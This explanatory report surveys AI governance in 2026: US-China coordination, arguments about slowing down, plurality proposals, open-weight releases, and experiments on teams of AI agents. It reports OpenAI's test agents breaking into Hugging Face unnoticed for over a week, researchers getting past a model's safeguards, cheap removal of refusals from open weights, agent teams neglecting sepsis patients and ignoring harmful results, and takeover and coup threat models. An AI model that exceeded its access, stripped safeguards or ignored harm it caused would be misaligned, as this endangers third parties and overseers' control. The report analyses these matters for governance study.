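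The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose agents from an American test broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick message could explain what had happened and help them stop the agents. But the American government would first have to know about the break-in, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents had done.

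China would also have to answer and believe the message. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to blame it on a runaway AI, so a useful alert would include evidence the other side could check, such as technical records of the agents' activity.

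Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report notes that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still unresolved.

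### How China describes its approach

China's government presents itself as more cooperative than the United States. In May, its Foreign Ministry said that the leading AI powers need to work together (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In September, it called the new dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). Beijing also courts developing countries. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi promoted open-source AI and promised training programmes for developing countries (Quartz, 2026). China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the event, according to Asia Times.

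Quartz reports that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, and that American officials have considered limiting companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The London think tank Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. It also sees little reason for the United States to bind its own companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Chatham House therefore expects durable governance to emerge only after a crisis, if at all.

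Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This is hard to verify from outside, because a government that wanted to race but lacked chips would build much the same data centres as one that had chosen not to race. If the United States loosened its chip controls, it would learn more about China's intentions but risk helping China catch up.

### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

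Critics of nearly every proposal for restraint say that China will not stop. If AI systems soon take over most AI research, even a short lead could become decisive. If the first country to automate research then moved ten times as fast, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the old speed, and its rival might never catch up. MIRI estimates that the American lead is about six months, and nobody can yet verify what Chinese companies are doing with their unreleased models. On these assumptions, a government that slowed down would take an enormous risk by trusting its rival to do the same.

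The claim is too strong when it covers *any* slowdown. A country with a six-month lead could work at half speed for a year before a rival at full speed drew level, and it could stop slowing before then. The rival may also slow down without meaning to. Chinese developers learn from American papers and models, so part of their progress depends on American progress. If that part is d, a lead of L months at a fraction f of full speed lasts

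L ÷ [(1 − d) × (1 − f)] months.

If half of the rival's progress depends on the leader's, the one year in the example becomes two years. Nobody has measured this share, d, and it would fall if Chinese developers came up with more of their own ideas.

Supporters of the chip controls can fairly say that they buy some time, but it is hard to argue both that the controls work well and that the United States has no time to spare. Automated research needs large numbers of chips to run vast numbers of AI agents. If the controls have left China with a small fraction of American capacity, a slowdown of a few months is less dangerous than its critics suggest. If the controls have failed, the American lead was never very secure.

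Rendall and colleagues reply more broadly that racing endangers both countries. At most one can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could cause a war through automated weapons or fear of a sudden shift in power. The winner could also lose control of its own superintelligence and so gain nothing from coming first. They want the United States to improve safety both on its own and through cooperation, and to avoid provoking a race China has not clearly joined.

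This argument will not persuade someone who thinks the danger of losing control is small, or who expects an American developer to be much more careful than a Chinese one. But a lead makes development safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to take precautions, so a country that refuses every slowdown for fear of China gets no safety benefit from being ahead.

### The race as an argument against regulation

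Talk of a race can weaken rules even where no treaty is involved. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Companies can use this argument to present commercial objections to a rule as patriotism.

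Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, says the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true: deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He disputes the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from a 2025 report and is weak evidence about today's models, though the lag of some months in late 2026 also suggests that leads are short. Short leads also support his opponents' case, because a burdensome rule could quickly put the United States behind.

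On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where companies had decades to adapt, so it may not apply to AI, which changes every few months. His third objection is more persuasive. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a country that abandons safeguards to develop them sooner will soon face rivals and criminals who have them too.

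How much a rule reduces the American lead over China depends on how long it delays developers. California's reporting duties probably take up very little of a large developer's research time. A compulsory two-week test before release would delay sales by about 8 percent of a six-month lead, but research could continue during the test. A halt to all large training runs would shorten the lead by a day for each day it lasted, unless China stopped too.

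## Plurality: many developers, reviewers and centres of decision

Even if the United States and China stayed evenly matched, two governments and a handful of companies would still make most of the important decisions about AI. Supporters of plurality want to spread those decisions among many independent developers, reviewers and public bodies. They expect these groups to catch mistakes that a single authority would miss, and to keep anyone from forcing a bad decision on everybody else.

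### Tang and Weyl's plurality

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, and the economist E. Glen Weyl did much to popularise the word "plurality". In their 2024 book *Plurality*, they use it to mean technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. Siddarth, Acemoglu, Weyl and colleagues had already warned in the 2021 paper *How AI Fails Us* that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power in "an engineering elite".

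One institution they favour is online deliberation. In 2015 a civic project working with Taiwan's government used a tool called Polis to help draft rules for Uber. Participants vote on each other's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. It then ranks the statements, roughly by multiplying the groups' levels of support, so that those with support in every group rank higher. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. If 95 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second support a statement, it has 78 percent support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.1. A statement with 65 percent support in both groups scores 0.42 and ranks higher. This limits the power of a large majority, and of officials who would otherwise choose whose views to hear.

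Quadratic funding, which Weyl developed with Vitalik Buterin and Zoë Hitzig, checks the power of rich donors. People give money to projects, and a central fund tops up each project until it has

(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²,

where each c is one person's gift. A hundred people who give $1 each secure $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 secures only $100. A government could use this to decide which safety research to support. But a donor who split $100 among a hundred fake accounts would also secure $10,000, and AI makes convincing fake people cheap. Quadratic funding therefore needs a reliable way to prove who is a real person, and whoever runs that system gains some power of their own.

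In 2024 Tang's ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and convened about 450 of them online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated celebrities. Taiwan passed a law that year requiring platforms to verify advertisers. Rules for taxis and advertisements are a less demanding test of public deliberation than a decision about whether to train a frontier model, which would involve secret evidence and a company that stood to lose billions.

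### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, so that people need no central protector. His examples include vaccines, air filters that stop viruses, and software with mathematically proven security. He also likes Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, which publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Such tools limit what attackers can do and give governments less excuse to take emergency powers.

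In January 2025 Buterin suggested legal liability as the first step if the defences were not ready in time. If that was not enough, he suggested a temporary cut of 90 to 99 percent in the world's available computing power. Large AI machines would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Each signature would cover every machine in the world, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's computers and leave another's running.

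This is hard control with divided authority. No single body can restart the machines, but any one of them could shut down the world's AI industry by refusing to sign. If two of the three signatures were enough, one body could no longer force a shutdown by refusing, but a government would need to capture two bodies instead of three.

### The Digital Gorilla and shared governance

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that laws go wrong by treating every AI system as a product, platform or infrastructure. A system qualifies as a societal actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. For example, the software a bank uses to freeze suspicious accounts might qualify. The claim is about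 how institutions work and does not depend on AI being conscious or having legal rights.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues track five kinds of power among these four actors: economic, epistemic (over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. They would divide authority among many bodies at different levels, as in federalism and the separation of powers. For the bank's software, a regulator might be able to order changes, which would check the bank's economic power. A separate tribunal might hear customers' complaints, which would check both the bank and the regulator.

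If a law treated software as an actor, a bank could blame its software for the bank's own decisions. The law would therefore have to keep the bank liable too, since the bank chose the system and profits from it. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it is of little help with China's government.

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone affected by AI should take part in regulating it. This would check regulators, who usually make rules from the top down, and large companies, which might otherwise write the rules for everyone. Taking part does not guarantee influence, though. The chapter recounts a late-night council hearing in Texas at which a woman asked whether the public would have a chance to weigh in. When the mayor told her she was doing so now, she asked whether she had any power.

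In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that Siddarth co-founded, used Polis to let about 1,000 Americans write principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained a research model on the public's principles, but it decided which ones to adopt for Claude. It later added one, on disability, to the constitution that guides Claude.

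### Resilience instead of control at the source

Societal resilience is the ability of institutions and the public to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central, mainly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, neither controlling a few developers nor aligning the models those developers release can be enough.

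The second reason is that, although Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, they think its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital, for instance, has to test a new system, retrain its staff and settle who is liable before the system changes much. Those delays leave time to build defences. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slowdown can also provide useful time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

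Narayanan and Kapoor set out more of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They point out that a model often lacks the context needed to identify a harmful request. A marketer and a fraudster might ask for the same persuasive email. The email provider can see that the fraudster has sent it to 50,000 strangers, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure. If a restricted model leaks, a society that relied on the restriction has few other defences.

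Resilience works best when people survive the first failure and have time to respond. A bank can refund stolen money, and a company can restore its files from a backup. A pandemic is harder to recover from. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine arrived extraordinarily fast, but it still took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and by then more than a million people had died. Recovery might be impossible if people lost control of a superintelligence.

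The argument also depends on institutions adapting quickly enough. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents, which suggests that AI cannot yet do open-ended research by itself. But if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, institutions will have less time to adapt to each new model. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* But the foundation controls OpenAI, so its grants alone will not create defenders who are independent of the developers.

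### Open-weight models

Open-weight models give power to many people, including some who will misuse it. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model privately, adapt it, and study it without asking the developer. Hugging Face used one to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused. But models described as "open" are often only partly open. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 but not its training data or code, as *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* notes, so outsiders could examine the model but not how Meta had produced it.

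Users can also remove the safeguards. The same chapter cites an estimate from the nonprofit Palisade Research that this cost about $200 for even the largest Llama 2 model, which cost an estimated $20 million to train. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer repair faults in their copies, withdraw them or see how people use them, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

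The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce this danger before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks, but kept general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models must exploit real software flaws.

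| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points. Without them it would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The released model is still far better at hacking than K3, probably because skill at writing software also helps with finding its faults, which seems to be true of models as well as people.

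Filtering hacking material out of the training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. A user can strip out the refusals for $200, but to restore the missing knowledge they have to supply hacking material and train the model on it. That would still cost much less than building a new model.

Moonshot aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro meets that standard on this test because DeepSeek's open model scores higher. But the standard lets the least cautious developer determine what everyone else can publish. If one company publishes a model that scores 95 percent, all the others can publish models that score as high without extending the frontier.

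A British government test suggests that controlling a model at its source can delay the spread of similar capabilities only briefly. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) reports that the American government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers got around Fable's safeguards and exposed Mythos's hacking abilities. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

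The institute estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That gives defenders time to use the closed models to find and repair software flaws before everyone has similar tools. This makes open releases safer for software than for biology, where a few months may be too short to develop a vaccine, let alone distribute it.

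Governments could also restrict publication. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Such a rule might be hard to reconcile with open weights, since people in any country can download them. A narrower rule could require developers to submit a model for outside testing some months before they publish it. Moonshot published the weights 12 days after announcing the model, which left outsiders little time to test it and persuade the company to wait.

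### More agents, less safety

Experiments with AI agents give some evidence on whether groups with more decision-makers are safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model: a manager that divided up the work and eight programmers. In one task, both the single agent and the team had to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

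The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

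The results differed when the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict how safely a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they saw a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviours explained much less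 of the gap in the news task.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, and to give the whole team a written safety specification.

In that study all the agents worked towards the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that worked for different people and shared a limited resource. It compared one agent acting for everyone with a separate agent for each person, in 77 scenarios across four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times. The next table covers three of the settings. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anyone else permanently losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

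| Shared resource | Model | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |
| Queue for software changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for software changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |

In the fourth setting, which involved group bookings and food orders, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. Agents were also more passive in larger groups. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

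The separate agents did not always need a lead agent to coordinate them. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent. For group orders, letting only a lead agent check out did no better than a plain retry. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages succeeded on 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, compared with 46 percent for a plain retry.

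Groups may also do better when their members differ. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave nine agents eight jobs to complete. Groups using a model called Sol finished an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent received a different number in its instructions, and 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Gemini showed a similar gain, but Haiku showed none. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when the group needs them to choose differently.

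### From agents to institutions

People also leave problems to one another. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, about the same as with a single listener.

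Bystanders seem to do better outside the laboratory. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and the chance that someone would help was higher when more people were present. Diffusion of responsibility is a risk for human groups, but it does not always outweigh the advantage of having more people who could act.

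Independent institutions should also have some advantages over a team of agents. A newspaper, a court and a rival company do not wait for a manager to assign them a task, and each may gain from exposing a mistake that the others missed. Copies of one model also share the same blind spots, as do human reviewers if they all trained at the same few companies or use the same tests. Ten such evaluators may be worth much less than ten independent opinions.

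The experiments also do not measure how well spreading power protects people from abuse, which is the main reason for spreading it. They measure how much plurality hinders coordination. The single agent in Paliskara and colleagues' study had no interests of its own and tried to serve everyone, but a government or company in that position might serve itself.

Their lesson about responsibility still seems useful. Under the White House Accord, a company's internal team, outside auditor and board committee could each assume that another had checked whether test agents can reach the internet. To make responsibility clear, the company could name one person who must check this before every test and has the power to stop the test. The auditor could then check that person's work.

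### One careless actor or one controller

Critics of plurality argue that a single careless actor could cause a catastrophe even if everyone else is careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a discovery that let almost anyone destroy a city with simple materials. Among billions of people, somebody would do it, so civilisation could survive only with extraordinary surveillance and global government.

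If each of n developers has a chance p of starting a catastrophe in a given year, and defences stop a share r of these, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − [1 − p(1 − r)]ⁿ.

The next table assumes that p is 1 percent, an invented figure, and that developers fail independently of one another.

| Share that defences stop | 1 developer | 10 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
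| None | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

On these figures a single developer is always safest, but the table omits the possibility that it abuses its power. Rulers have historically needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups and repression often fail when they refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could replace these soldiers and officials. If only one organisation had the most capable AI, nobody else might be able to resist it. MIRI's drafters fear something similar but conclude that governments should stop superintelligence rather than spread it.

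Suppose a sole controller has a 5 percent chance each year of seizing power, and that spreading development among several organisations removes this risk. Ten developers are then safer than one if defences stop more than about 43 percent of failures, but a hundred are safer only if defences stop about 95 percent. These thresholds depend a lot on the 5 percent figure, which is invented and which nobody knows how to estimate, but some other assumptions clearly favour one side.

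| Question | Answer that favours dispersal | Answer that favours one controller |
|---|---|---|
| Can society recover from a failure? | Usually | Perhaps not from the first serious one |
| Is defence as easy as attack? | Yes, or nearly | No |
| How many groups could build a dangerous system? | A few | Thousands |
| Could anyone remove a bad controller? | No | Yes, through courts, elections or a divided authority |

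The evidence from 2026 on cyberattacks leans towards dispersal with strong defences. Most of the damage so far has been repairable, and open models caught up with closed ones within months anyway. The case for restriction is much stronger for engineered diseases and for systems that people might be unable to shut down, because the harm from a single failure could be permanent.

The effect of plurality also depends on whether it adds people who can start something or people who can stop it. In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg used the term "unilateralist's curse" for the risk that grows with the number of people who can act alone. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and any of them can release it, the chance that at least one does so is 65 percent. If release instead requires approval from three independent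 reviewers with the same error rate, the chance that all three wrongly approve it is one in a thousand.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes it more likely that a safe model is blocked. If each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, three reviewers would block 27 percent of safe models, and ten would block 65 percent. Blocking that many may be reasonable for systems that could start a pandemic, but not for ordinary coding assistants, so the number of required approvals should rise with the harm a wrong approval could do.
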